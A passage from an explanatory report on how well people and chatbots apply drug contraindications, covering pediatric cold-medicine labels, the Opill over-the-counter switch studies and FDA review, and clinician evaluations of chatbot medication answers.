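The results do not seem to have appeared in a journal. But Yin (2024), in a talk at an FDA workshop (*Nonprescription Analgesic/Antipyretic Drug Development in Children 2 to <12 years of Age*), described an experiment with the same four panels and 297 English- or Spanish-speaking parents. This is almost certainly the same trial. Each parent looked at five labels. The odds of a correct decision were four times as high with the written warning as with no age information, and twice as high as with the age range alone. Adding the pictogram appears to have made no difference.

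Odds are the number of correct decisions for each wrong one, so doubling the odds does not double the share of parents who decide correctly. If half of parents decided correctly from the age range, the warning would raise that share to 67%. If 80% already did, the warning would raise it to 89%. Yin's slides don't give the actual percentages, so it is unclear how many parents still decided wrongly with the best label.

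Because the panels were assigned at random, the gain must come from the wording. Parents who already understood the age range would have gained little from a sentence spelling it out, so the trial is the best evidence here that some errors are failures to find or understand a warning. It is weaker evidence about whether parents ignore warnings they understand, because it is easy to agree with a warning when your child isn't coughing.

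### Facts that are harder to check than age

Other warnings depend on what the child has already taken. In an earlier experiment that Yin describes, 300 parents imagined they had given their child acetaminophen (paracetamol) and now wanted to add a cold medicine. Some of the choices also contained acetaminophen, so picking one of them would have given the child a double dose. About one in three parents chose correctly, no better than chance. Those with low health literacy had ten times the odds of making an error.

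Checking a medicine against a child's allergies requires knowledge that may not be on the label. In *What do Australian & New Zealand caregivers know about children's ibuprofen?* (2018), Mullan, Burns and colleagues surveyed 219 people who had bought a children's brand of ibuprofen. More than three quarters had a university qualification. The questions covered contraindications and precautions.

| The child... | Correct answer | Share who gave it |
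|---|---|---|
| is allergic to ibuprofen | Do not give | 91.3% |
| is allergic to aspirin | Do not give | 28.3% |
| is allergic to milk products | Can give | 40.2% |
| is allergic to eggs | Can give | 36.5% |
| is gluten intolerant | Can give | 34.7% |
| takes other medicines | Ask first | 93.2% |
| has asthma | Ask first | 81.3% |
| is under 12 months old | Ask first | 77.6% |

The caregivers did well when the allergy had the same name as the medicine. To get the aspirin question right, they needed to read the package closely or know that the two drugs are related, and few did. Many were probably guessing or unsure. General caution can't explain the pattern, because people who refused the medicine for every allergy would have been right about aspirin.

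The survey gave caregivers the dosing chart but not the warnings, so it measured what they knew, not how well they could read the package. It also can't show that they disregard warnings, since someone who doesn't know that an aspirin allergy matters isn't choosing to ignore it. Because of such gaps in knowledge, a child with an aspirin allergy might get a drug that could cause a reaction, and a child who can't drink milk might needlessly go without relief for a fever.

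## Women deciding whether an over-the-counter contraceptive pill is safe for them

An adult choosing a medicine for herself has an advantage over a parent reading a label for a baby, because she knows most of her own medical history. How much this helps became clearer in 2023, when the FDA and its outside advisers reviewed HRA Pharma's request to sell Opill, a daily contraceptive pill, without a prescription. No daily contraceptive pill was then sold over the counter in the United States. HRA Pharma had to show that women who shouldn't take Opill would decide against it using only the label.

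Opill contains norgestrel, a progestin (a synthetic relative of the hormone progesterone), and no oestrogen. The FDA first approved it as a prescription medicine in 1973. The over-the-counter label tells women not to use it if they have or have ever had breast cancer, because the hormone may make some tumours grow or come back. This warning is a contraindication. The label also tells women to ask a doctor first if they have unexplained bleeding between periods, which can be a sign of cancer, a thyroid disorder or a pregnancy outside the womb. This is only a precaution, although the prescribing information for the same tablet lists undiagnosed bleeding as a contraindication.

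### Understanding a warning and applying it

In a label comprehension study, people read a drug label and answer questions about it, usually involving an invented person. They can look back at the label as often as they like. One question about Opill was whether it was OK for a woman who had had breast cancer to use the pill.

In a self-selection study, people decide whether a medicine is okay for them, given the label and their own health. As the FDA (2023) explains in its briefing document on Opill, interviewers take a medical history only after the person has decided, because earlier questions would hint at which warnings matter. Researchers who recruit people with a particular condition usually don't tell them why they were chosen.

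A comprehension study tests whether people can find and understand a warning, while a self-selection study also tests whether they recognise that it applies to them. People can pass the first and fail the second because a comprehension question about an invented woman gives them the important fact. Once the interviewer has mentioned breast cancer, the reader only has to look for those words on the label. A woman deciding for herself has to think of the fact unprompted and see that it is relevant, when she may already want the pill.

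The FDA and the company agree on pass marks in advance. The mark is typically 90% for critical warnings and 85% for the share of a general population that makes the right choice. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to reach the mark, so a small study needs a better result than a large one. With about 160 people, roughly 95% have to answer correctly for the lower end to reach 90%. The agency calls these marks targets, not "hard stops", and weighs a missed target against the medicine's benefits.

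### The breast cancer warning

The final comprehension study included 477 women and girls aged 11 to 50 who had never had breast cancer. The FDA judged that 84% of them understood "Do not use if you have or ever had breast cancer", with a confidence interval of 80% to 87%. The company marked answers more leniently and put the figure at 88%. Both figures fell short of the target, as did the results for six of the other 13 critical messages.

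Much of the trouble came from another instruction on the same label, to ask a doctor before use if you had ever had "any cancer". Because that includes breast cancer, a reader who found this line first could take it as the answer, even though it was only a precaution. The FDA had advised the company to write "other types of cancer" instead, but the company had not made the change.

Some of the answers marked wrong would still have led to a safe decision. Several people said the invented woman should not take the pill, but quoted the line about asking a doctor as the reason. The 84% therefore fairly measures how many people told the two warnings apart, but it probably understates how many would have kept her off the pill. Girls aged 11 to 14 did better on this question than adults (96% against 79%). Perhaps adults are more used to thinking that a doctor can overrule a label, though the study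 didn't test this.

HRA Pharma recruited 206 women aged 31 to 50 with current or past breast cancer for the self-selection study, according to its briefing document, *Opill (Norgestrel 0.075 mg Tablets) for Rx-to-OTC Switch* (2023). Seven said the pill was okay for them. A panel of doctors hired by the company decided that one of the seven could reasonably take it, because her own doctor had told her that her cancer was not hormone-sensitive and that she could use any contraceptive. The other six answers counted as errors.

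The FDA's reviewers counted her answer as an error after all, along with those of four women who had said they would need to ask a doctor. The reviewers thought "do not use" has to mean no, because a woman who can't easily see a doctor might start the pill while she waits.

| How the answers were counted | Women who correctly rejected the pill | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Company's count | 200 of 206 (97%) | 94% to 99% |
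| FDA's count | 195 of 206 (95%) | 91% to 97% |
| FDA's count, if the reason also had to be right | 191 of 206 (93%) | 88% to 96% |
| The same, without women who could not have children | 179 of 194 (92%) | 88% to 96% |

The study passes on the first two counts and narrowly fails on the others. Requiring the right reason is strict, since a woman who rejects the pill because she dislikes hormones is just as safe. But it is a better test of the label, because the label didn't cause her decision.

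The six women, all with normal literacy, made different mistakes. One thought the pill was "for people who ever had breast cancer", the opposite of what the warning means. Another, who had been diagnosed a month earlier and had not started treatment, checked the label for allergies and interacting medicines and found nothing that applied to her. According to HRA Pharma, she did not yet think of her cancer as a reason to avoid the pill. A third said the pill was okay, but she had a contraceptive device in her womb and didn't need it.

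The two briefing documents disagree about what these women had noticed. The FDA's reviewers found no sign that any of the six knew of a label statement that ruled out the pill for them. HRA Pharma reports that two of them named their breast cancer when the interviewer asked, right after they decided, whether anything on the label applied to them. If HRA Pharma is right, those two could repeat the warning but had still decided the pill was safe for them.

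Women who had had breast cancer did better when deciding for themselves than other people did when deciding for the fictional woman. The way answers were scored explains part of this, but most of the patients had probably also heard from a cancer doctor that they should avoid hormones. The study had no group that decided without the label, so it can't distinguish between what the patients learned from the label and what they already knew.

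### Bleeding that feels normal

The company's main study, ACCESS, ran from 2019 to 2021 and was closer to real shopping. In it, 1,772 people read the package at a pharmacy, at a clinic or, during the pandemic, at home, and said whether the pill was okay for them. They then said whether they wanted to buy it, and 883 used it for up to 24 weeks.

At the first interview, 25 participants reported unexplained bleeding that they had not discussed with a doctor. The FDA counted 17 of them (68%) as wrongly judging the pill suitable for themselves. Because the group was so small, the true share could be anywhere from just under half to about 85%.

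Even that count was generous in one respect. The reviewers' case listing shows that 22 of the 25 first said the pill was okay, but the reviewers excused five of them for mentioning a doctor when asked about buying it. The bleeding wasn't always why they mentioned a doctor. For example, one wanted advice about other pills she was taking.

HRA Pharma's figure was much lower. It counted 22 women with this kind of bleeding and classed seven of them as choosing the pill, because it treated most of those who didn't want to buy it as having turned it down. One of the seven spoke to a doctor about the bleeding during the study. The other six did not, because the bleeding was infrequent or seemed normal to them.

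Their explanation helps show why this warning is harder to apply than the one about breast cancer. A doctor diagnoses breast cancer, but a woman has to notice unexplained bleeding herself, decide that it isn't just how her body works and realise that she has no explanation for it. The longer it goes on, the more ordinary it can seem. One participant had always had spotting and had never asked a doctor about it because, she said, "it's normal to me". Another was 40 and had had occasional abnormal bleeding for five years without seeing anyone.

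Others had an explanation for only part of the problem. One woman had talked to her gynaecologist about long periods but not about the spotting between them. Another's doctor had blamed a contraceptive injection, but she had stopped the injections three or four years earlier and was still bleeding. Both could truthfully have said they had seen a doctor about bleeding.

At least one woman wanted the pill because she had been bleeding all month and the label said that periods might stop. The label mentioned bleeding in several places because Opill often causes irregular periods. It told women to ask a doctor about some bleeding before starting, to expect some changes while taking the pill, and to see a doctor about very heavy or long periods but keep taking the tablets. In the comprehension study, 86% understood the warning about bleeding before use (confidence interval 83% to 89%), and those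 who got it wrong tended to confuse it with the label's other instructions about bleeding.

The position of the warning may also have mattered. One participant with unexplained bleeding correctly said that none of the "do not use" conditions applied to her. The label listed bleeding among the reasons to ask a doctor instead. Another participant said, "I don't really look at the label", so better wording would not have helped her.

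After ACCESS, the company removed "unexplained" from the warning and added "and you have not already talked to a doctor". It tested that version for comprehension, then put "unexplained" back into the label it submitted. The change gives women a simpler question to answer, but neither study tested the exact sentence proposed for sale. The FDA's reviewers also thought the warning was too narrow because it left out periods that were unusually heavy or lasted more than eight days.

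HRA Pharma replied that the risk was low. It said that cancers of the womb and cervix are rare before the age of 50, affecting about 0.04% and 0.05% of women respectively, and that most bleeding between periods has a harmless cause. The pill would not be expected to make an underlying disease worse. The danger is that a diagnosis could be delayed if a woman blames the pill for bleeding that began before she took it.

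### Why the same study scored 85% and 27%

The dispute over bleeding was part of a larger one about how many of the people in ACCESS who should have turned the pill down did so. These people included men, pregnant women and people with cancer. The company reported that 85% of them turned it down, while the FDA reported 27%.

| Stage of the count | Should have turned the pill down | Did so | Share |
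|---|---|---|---|
| Company's final count | 78 | 66 | 85% (75% to 92%) |
| After the FDA stopped treating most refusals to buy as rejections | 78 | 40 | 51% |
| After the FDA also re-read the histories of people with cancer, liver disease or bleeding | 92 | 25 | 27% (18% to 37%) |

The biggest change concerned 367 people who said the pill was okay for them but they didn't want to buy it. HRA Pharma counted them as rejecting it. The FDA objected that people decline to buy a pill for reasons unrelated to its label, such as already having a contraceptive. A woman with unexplained bleeding who doesn't need the pill today may need it next year, and she will already believe, wrongly, that it is safe for her.

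HRA Pharma argued that many people interpret "okay for you" as a question about whether they like the product. In its slides for the FDA meeting, the company gave the example of a 25-year-old man who said yes because the pill seemed easy to use. Asked why he wouldn't buy it, he replied that he was a man. Counting his answer as a failure of the label seems harsh. But the FDA's point holds for a woman who decided against buying the pill because she already had a contraceptive, and the published totals don't show how many cases there were of each kind.

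The scores also measure different things, as the 85% is closer to an estimate of who might take the pill unwisely, while the 27% is a better measure of how well people applied the label. Of the 12 people the company still counted as errors, five were women who didn't know they were pregnant, two were men and three others could not become pregnant. None of these ten would benefit from the pill, but the company saw little risk to them. It thought only one of the 12, a woman who had had breast cancer, faced a risk that might matter clinically.

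By the FDA's count, ACCESS included two women with a history of breast cancer who judged the pill suitable, and one of them tried to buy it. The label at that time prohibited use after any cancer. One woman in remission said that the pill didn't seem to have side effects that would "interfere with my type of cancer". She treated a reason not to start the medicine as something to look for in the list of side effects, which looks like the confusion that Amoozegar and colleagues found on drug websites.

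Almost none of this shows in the overall score. Of the 1,772 participants, 1,680 could take the pill, and 1,483 of those chose it. Of the 92 who could not take it, 25 correctly turned it down, so 1,508 people (85%) made the right decision overall. The score would have been 89% if the warnings had stopped all 92 from choosing the pill and 84% if they had stopped none, a difference of only five percentage points.

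HRA Pharma's formula for the overall score was even less sensitive. It left out the 197 people who could have taken the pill but declined, reasonably, because declining did them no harm. With the FDA's counts, that formula gives 96%. It would still have given 94%, above the 85% pass mark, if none of the 92 had heeded the label. This is why the FDA treats the decisions of people who should not take a medicine as the critical result and sets a separate, higher pass mark for them.

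### A pill with more contraindications

The label of a combined pill, which contains oestrogen as well as a progestin, has to warn about more conditions than the label of a progestin-only pill. Guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as HRA Pharma summarises it, lists 16 absolute contraindications for combined pills and one, current breast cancer, for progestin-only pills. Oestrogen raises the risk of blood clots, so women who have had a clot in a deep vein generally should not take a combined pill. The same guidance allows them to take a progestin-only pill because the advantages usually outweigh the risks.

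Researchers tested a pilot label for an over-the-counter combined pill on 163 people. For nearly all of the label's communication objectives, at least 95% of participants answered correctly. Only 89% did so for the blood-clot contraindication (confidence interval roughly 83% to 93%), which means about 18 people got it wrong. The clot warning would have failed the standard that the FDA applied to Opill's critical warnings.

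An average would hide a weak result on the clot warning here too. Suppose the label had 20 objectives, and 95% of readers understood each of the other 19 while 89% understood the clot warning. The average would be 94.7%. If only half the readers had understood the clot warning, the average would still be 92.8%, and a summary that gave only the average would make the label look good.

The pilot tested comprehension, so it doesn't show what women who had had a clot would decide. They might do better than 89%, as the breast cancer patients did, because a clot is a memorable diagnosis. Other contraindications to combined pills are more like unexplained bleeding, in that a woman may not realize she has one. She may not know that her blood pressure is very high, or that seeing zigzag lines before a headache means she has migraine with aura. Clearer wording won't give her a blood pressure reading,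 which is one argument for software that collects the facts and decides whether she is eligible.

### Limited literacy and impossible doses

The FDA also doubted that the participants resembled future customers. It asks for about a third of participants in such studies to have limited literacy, meaning they read at or below an eighth-grade level (about age 13 or 14). The share was 26% in the final comprehension study, 13% in the self-selection part of ACCESS and only 5% (10 of 206 women) in the breast cancer study, where more than three quarters had a college degree. HRA Pharma replied that studies of people with a particular disease often attract educated volunteers. It also considered people with limited literacy well represented in ACCESS.

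The shortage of participants with limited literacy probably inflated the results for directions more than the result for the breast cancer warning. In the comprehension study, 83% of people with limited literacy understood that warning, compared with 84% of the rest. The gap was much wider for the statement that Opill is not a morning-after pill (57% against 82%) and for the instruction to use a condom after a missed tablet (71% against 88%). But ten women are too few to show how patients with limited literacy would choose for themselves.

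The other objection concerned the diaries in which participants recorded the tablets they took. Of the 883 users, 261 (30%) reported taking more tablets than the study had given them. The company blamed honest mistakes and deliberate over-reporting, since participants were paid for each day they filled in the diary. When it excluded these people, the results barely changed, with tablets taken on about 92% of days. The FDA replied that others might have over-reported by smaller amounts without being detected. When its reviewers made a deliberately pessimistic estimate by counting everything from the 261 as incorrect use, the figure fell to 62%.

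The diaries provide little evidence about contraindications, but the study had a similar weakness in how it checked whether women had asked for advice. Twenty participants were taking a medicine or herbal product that can make Opill less effective, and under the label's instructions they should have asked a doctor or pharmacist first. HRA Pharma judged that 19 had acted acceptably, including six who had talked to a health professional about something else. The FDA accepted only the two who turned the pill down and gave this warning as the reason. Three more had spoken to a professional about Opill, but the study had not recorded whether they did so before starting it. ACCESS also gave participants no way to leave, consult a doctor and come back with a decision, which is what people are supposed to do when a precaution applies to them.

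### Why the advisers voted 17 to 0

On 10 May 2023, the FDA's outside advisers, who had seen all of these objections, voted unanimously that the benefits of selling Opill without a prescription would exceed the risks. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023) record that the advisers relied on broad clinical experience as well as the company's data.

Many of the advisers' reasons had little to do with the label. One said that nearly all women who have had breast cancer see an oncologist and know to avoid hormones. Another said that abnormal bleeding is among the most common reasons for seeing a women's health provider, so serious causes were unlikely to go unnoticed. The committee was also reassured that 72% of participants with unexplained bleeding had told a health professional about it. This reasoning is weakest for women who have no doctor, who are among those an over-the-counter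 pill is meant to help.

The advisers compared these risks with the risks of having no effective contraception. About 45% of US pregnancies are unintended, and the contraceptives then sold without a prescription, such as condoms and spermicides, fail more often in typical use than the pill. The FDA was concerned about people with limited literacy, but the committee considered them a priority group because they have the highest risk of unintended pregnancy, and saw that risk as a reason to approve the pill. According to the minutes, members did not comment on how little the data showed about this group.

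The vote was therefore a judgement that mistakes would be rare and mostly minor compared with the benefit. A label that worked equally well might not be good enough for a combined pill, because a missed contraindication could lead to a blood clot.

The FDA approved Opill in July 2023, and it went on sale in March 2024. Sales figures can't settle the argument about the warnings, because they leave out women who read the box and decided not to buy. Settling it would take a study of buyers' medical histories, ideally one that also recorded what they had read before deciding. No such study seems to have appeared so far.

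## Clinicians grading chatbot answers to patients' medication questions

HRA Pharma had to measure how well women understood the warnings on Opill before it could sell the pill without a prescription. Consumer chatbots can answer questions about the same pill without any such study. Most of the evidence on their answers comes from clinicians who ask chatbots questions and grade the replies. These grades help assess the first of the five steps from warning to action, which is whether the text contains the warning at all. No patients take part, so the grades don't measure what a reader would understand or do.

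### Four chatbots and 222 common searches

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, built their test from questions suggested by a search engine. They took 91 from a Google collection of common health searches and gathered another 131 in the same way to cover women's and children's health. All 222 ask for advice, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" and "How should I treat pregnancy acne?" The published examples rarely name a medicine, but many invite the chatbot to suggest one.

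In late 2024 the researchers entered each question, with nothing added, on the public websites of four chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Fifteen doctors graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They called an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified doctor in the relevant specialty would write. They also marked it "unsafe" if a patient or caregiver could cause harm by acting on any part of it.

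The doctors found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. They rated between 5.0% (Claude) and 13.5% (GPT-4o) of each chatbot's answers unsafe. Llama's answers contained false, outdated or otherwise problematic content more than three times as often as Claude's. The chatbots differed little in how often they left out a critical fact, which happened in 18% to 22% of their answers.

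Some of the published examples involve a contraindication or something close to one. Asked about breastfeeding after surgery, Llama answered that most anaesthetics and pain medicines are safe. But opioids, which are commonly used for pain after surgery, can slow the baby's breathing. Gemini recommended potassium-rich foods to someone who wanted to lower their blood pressure quickly, without mentioning that potassium can build up to dangerous levels in people who have chronic kidney disease or take certain heart and blood pressure drugs. GPT-4o suggested water for a constipated baby, although babies under six months should not have any. Food and water aren't medicines, but the mistake is of the same kind, because the advice suits most people and doesn't mention the few it could hurt.

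The researchers explained "unsafe" to the graders with the example of a chatbot recommending isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. That would be a clear missed contraindication, but it is not among the chatbot answers they published.

Only one doctor graded each question, and a different doctor might have rated some answers differently. The study also didn't measure how often doctors themselves give unsafe answers. Draelos and colleagues expect the rate to be far less than 5%, since a doctor can check the patient's record or ask a follow-up question, which is plausible.

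Asking a second chatbot would have helped with some questions. All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to nine. If they had failed independently, those counts would have been about 49 and two, so they tended to fail on some of the same questions. One of the nine was "How do I get rid of my child's phlegm cough?", which is roughly the question that parents of the infants in the cold medicine study were trying to answer from the box. On another 133 questions, the grades were mixed. A patient who compared two answers to one of these might have noticed a disagreement, but would still have had to work out which answer to believe.

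All four models are now obsolete. Draelos and colleagues acknowledged that the companies had updated the chatbots while the doctors were still grading, and that the share of unsafe answers had probably changed.

### Accurate answers with pieces missing

Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, measured separately how much of a chatbot's answer about cancer tablets was true and how much was missing. Patients take these drugs at home, often without a specialist pharmacist to advise them. The researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini four questions about each of 20 drugs, covering precautions (in the everyday sense), storage, side effects and interactions. They asked each question three times and compared the 471 answers with fact sheets that a German university hospital uses in caring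 for such patients.

| Average per answer | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the statements that matched the fact sheet | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| Share of the fact sheet's statements that the answer covered | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Reading level | College | US grades 10 to 12 |

Both chatbots wrote well above the sixth-grade level (about age 11 or 12) that the American Medical Association recommends for health information. The answers date from June 2024, and their makers have since replaced both models. The first two rows suggest that both chatbots left out much more of the fact sheet's content than they got wrong. By a rough multiplication, Gemini got about 2% wrong and left out about 31%, while Copilot got about 4% wrong and left out about 40%.

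Copilot's answers were incomplete even though they typically contained five statements, compared with four in the fact sheets' answers. Some of Copilot's statements covered things the fact sheets' answers didn't, and the researchers didn't grade those for accuracy.

The question "Are there any precautions to take when taking [drug]?" produced the least complete answers from both chatbots, but also the most accurate ones. For example, if the fact sheet gives four precautions and the answer correctly gives only one of them, the answer scores 100% for accuracy and 25% for completeness. A patient who checked that one statement against the leaflet would find it correct, and might reasonably trust the rest of the answer more.

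Contraindications seem likely to be among the missing items, though the main results don't report them separately. A storage question has more or less one answer, but a medicine can have a dozen contraindications (the German professional texts discussed earlier average 11.7). A short answer has room for advice that applies to everyone who takes the drug, but little room for a list of conditions that most readers don't have. Users also often don't mention the condition that matters. The model may also have learned less about a drug's contraindications than about its uses, which *LABEL* (2026) tests.

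In one study, the chatbots left out advice that was close to a contraindication. Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, collected 76 drug questions that members of the public had posted in Thai, mostly on medical websites and a large online forum. Pharmacists graded the answers that three chatbots gave in March 2025. High-risk answers were rare, but all three chatbots gave one in the pregnancy and breastfeeding category, where they failed to advise contraception with a medicine that calls for it. A woman who relied on such an answer could become pregnant while taking a drug that might harm the fetus, even if everything the answer said about the drug was true.

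The researchers asked the chatbots one question from each category again after one, seven and 14 days. The wrong answers were still wrong, so repeating a question would not have exposed the error.

### Weighing an omission by the harm it could do

A completeness score gives a missing statement about pregnancy the same weight as a missing statement about storage. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark that weights each omission by the harm it could cause. Its latest version, from July 2026, starts with 100 cases based on real Stanford consultations in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Specialists also approved ten variants of each case, with changes to details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

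For each case, the researchers listed many actions a doctor might take, 4,249 across the benchmark, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the answer should recommend the action, and 3 or less means it should not. Leaving out an action rated 9 counts as a severe error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 counts as a severe error of commission. An error could count as severe only if all three doctors agreed. Language models then matched each answer to the ratings, and their agreement with doctors was about as high as the doctors' agreement with one another.

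The figures below, from Klaus and MacCarthy's *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (2026), are the share of cases, by system, in which following the advice could have caused severe harm.

| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
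| Four tools for clinicians that use retrieval | 2.9% to 5.4% |

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. (Klaus and MacCarthy give 77%, which seems to come from an earlier version.)

The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* doesn't support Klaus and MacCarthy's conclusion that the best general chatbot gives potentially severely harmful answers to health questions almost one time in ten. Its cases are ones that a primary care doctor had been unable to resolve, and *First, do NOHARM* warns against reading the scores as real-world rates. The cases are also easier than lay questions in one way, because the referring doctor has written down the relevant history and the researchers added details where a case was unclear. Someone who types "can I take ibuprofen for my back" supplies almost none of this information.

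An omission in this benchmark is an action that the answer should have recommended, such as a test, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The grading was also strict, so an action that an answer only implied often counted as missing. The 80% therefore doesn't mean that models mostly fail by forgetting contraindications. A missed contraindication would more often appear as an error of commission, because the model recommends a treatment that the patient shouldn't have. In one published case, a woman with advanced skin cancer wanted to continue nivolumab, an immune therapy, after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and called routine retreatment unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

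Bad advice and missing information can be hard to tell apart in a patient's conversation with a chatbot. If a man mentions his old ulcer and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, that is bad advice. If he doesn't mention it and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen without listing ulcers as a reason to avoid it, the answer is missing information, but he still ends up taking the same drug.

*IatroBench* (2026) tested six models and scored harm from omissions separately from harm in what the models wrote. Omissions scored higher in every model for which the paper gives both figures in detail. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for what it wrote. The main scores came from Claude Opus, which was also one of the six models tested, so the score it gave itself is somewhat suspect. The general pattern is harder to dismiss because the doctors and pharmacologists who graded answers by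 hand also found it.

### How far the older rates still hold

Nobody seems to have tested the models people use at the end of 2026 on the 222 questions. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), from November, still cites the 5% to 13% range for unsafe answers. Even the newest general models in the July benchmark already have successors.

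The 2024 and 2026 figures don't show whether chatbot answers became safer, because the tests were too different. In 2024, a doctor read an answer to a short question and gave an opinion, and 5.0% of Claude's answers were unsafe. The 2026 test used specialist cases and graded answers against long lists of expected actions, and 13.6% of Claude's answers were potentially severe. The models could have improved a great deal between the two tests despite the higher figure.

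Narrower tests suggest that chatbots have improved. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* describes a study in which ChatGPT judged whether drugs were safe for people with kidney disease. Its agreement with a standard drug reference rose from 64.5% with GPT-3.5 to 81.4% with GPT-4. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, GPT-5 identified 95% of the important drug interactions in 40 invented surgical cases. However, those cases named the drugs, and patients may not remember all of theirs.

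Other recent tests are less reassuring. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes one in which a fifth of the answers from five consumer chatbots were "highly problematic". *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested five chatbots on nerve pain from diabetes, and each gave at least one answer that met the researchers' threshold for possible harm. Because a single answer was enough to count, this result is weak evidence of how often a patient would get a harmful one.

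*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) is the most relevant of the new tests because it directly concerns contraindications. It put 467 questions to 28 models. The models did well when a stated fact about the patient pointed to a familiar contraindication. But some questions came in pairs, with one detail changed so that a safety rule no longer applied or applied differently. On these, average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1%. The models often noted the new detail in their reasoning but still gave the old answer. They had particular trouble dropping a warning that no longer applied. A chatbot could therefore needlessly tell a patient not to take a drug, much as the ibuprofen buyers in Australia and New Zealand wrongly ruled out the medicine for children with egg or milk allergies.

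The late-2024 percentages are best read as results for the chatbots of that time. The rate of plainly false or dangerous statements has probably fallen since, but it is unknown by how much. The finding about omissions seems more likely to still hold, because it recurs across three years of models, in several countries and under different grading methods. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, informally tested four chatbots in October and similarly concluded that the answers were good and the remaining problem was omissions.

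The tools for clinicians did best on the Stanford cases, but Klaus and MacCarthy note that the public can't use them. These tools also make mistakes about medicines. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a dangerously high dose and misinterpreted research in answers from OpenEvidence, one of the four.

### Compared with a leaflet, a search or no advice

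A chatbot that leaves out a third of the precautions may still be better than what the patient would otherwise have used. *First, do NOHARM* makes this argument, and reports that recommending nothing scored worse than every model it tested. The argument is strong for a patient who needs a test and has no specialist to order it, but weaker for contraindications, where doing nothing often means not taking the drug, which is the safe choice. The better comparison is with someone who already has the medicine and will take it without any advice. Even an incomplete answer could help that person, as long as it doesn't reassure them.

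Doctors also leave things out. The same researchers gave some of the cases to 101 generalist doctors in the United States. The doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with ordinary references, but they often ignored its good suggestions, and even with its help they scored below many AI systems working alone. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which rewards a full written plan that a busy doctor may not see as their job to write. Still, chatbots should not be compared with an ideal doctor who never forgets a warning.

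The official leaflet has the advantage that it should list every contraindication, but the Swedish questionnaire and the American tests of Medication Guides suggest that people don't read it or don't understand it. If every leaflet contained a certain warning and 50% of patients found and understood it, a chatbot that included the warning in 70% of its answers would do as well if 72% of the people shown the warning understood it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an incomplete text can inform more people than a complete one. No trial in this literature seems to have compared leaflets with chatbots on contraindications. The chatbot answers about cancer tablets were written for readers with at least ten years of schooling, which is a reason not to assume that chatbots already inform more people than leaflets do.

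In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that chatbots explain things in plain language at any hour and may be the only affordable advice for people without access to care. In a US survey they cite, 65% of those who used AI for health advice named speed as a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. A woman who would rather not ask the pharmacist about contraception in front of a queue may learn from a chatbot about a contraindication she would otherwise have missed.

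Some people, though, use a chatbot instead of seeing a professional. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a Gallup survey in which 14% of respondents said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a health provider in the previous 30 days. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, but in others the doctor might have asked about kidney disease before suggesting a painkiller.

Web search is the closest alternative to a chatbot, and the two are becoming harder to tell apart. Google now places an AI summary above its results for health questions, and some chatbots search the web before they answer. The sources these chatbots find vary in quality. In the cancer study, two established health websites, drugs.com and mayoclinic.org, supplied 40.2% of Copilot's citations. In the Thai study, Copilot's sources included Pantip, the same public forum from which the researchers had taken nearly half of their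 questions. A searcher who opens the official leaflet can read the full list under "Do not take", but a summary may leave some of those items out.

Errors in a leaflet are also easier to correct than errors in a chatbot's answers. Everyone with the same edition has the same text, so a pharmacist who spots a missing warning can report it and the regulator can have the leaflet changed. DeVerna and colleagues argue that harm from a chatbot usually leaves no record outside the company that runs it. They describe a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and went into hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned of the chatbot only once he was well enough to tell them, and they could not recover the conversation. He remembered the advice he had followed, but a patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen may not know that the answer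 should have mentioned ulcers.

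## Why language models miss contraindications, and what looking up the label changes

Clinicians who graded chatbot answers found more omissions than errors. One possible reason is that language models learn from text with more information about what a medicine treats than about who should not take it. *LABEL*, a November 2026 study from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, tested this idea by comparing how often ordinary text mentions the same medicines' uses and contraindications, then checking which of those facts models know.

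### Uses appear in print more often than contraindications

The researchers took their facts from PrimeKG, a public database that links drugs to diseases. They chose 574 drugs and randomly drew three indications (conditions the drug treats) and three contraindications for each, for a total of 1,722 facts of each kind. Comparing facts about the same drug matters because a famous drug has a longer Wikipedia article and more research papers than an obscure one.

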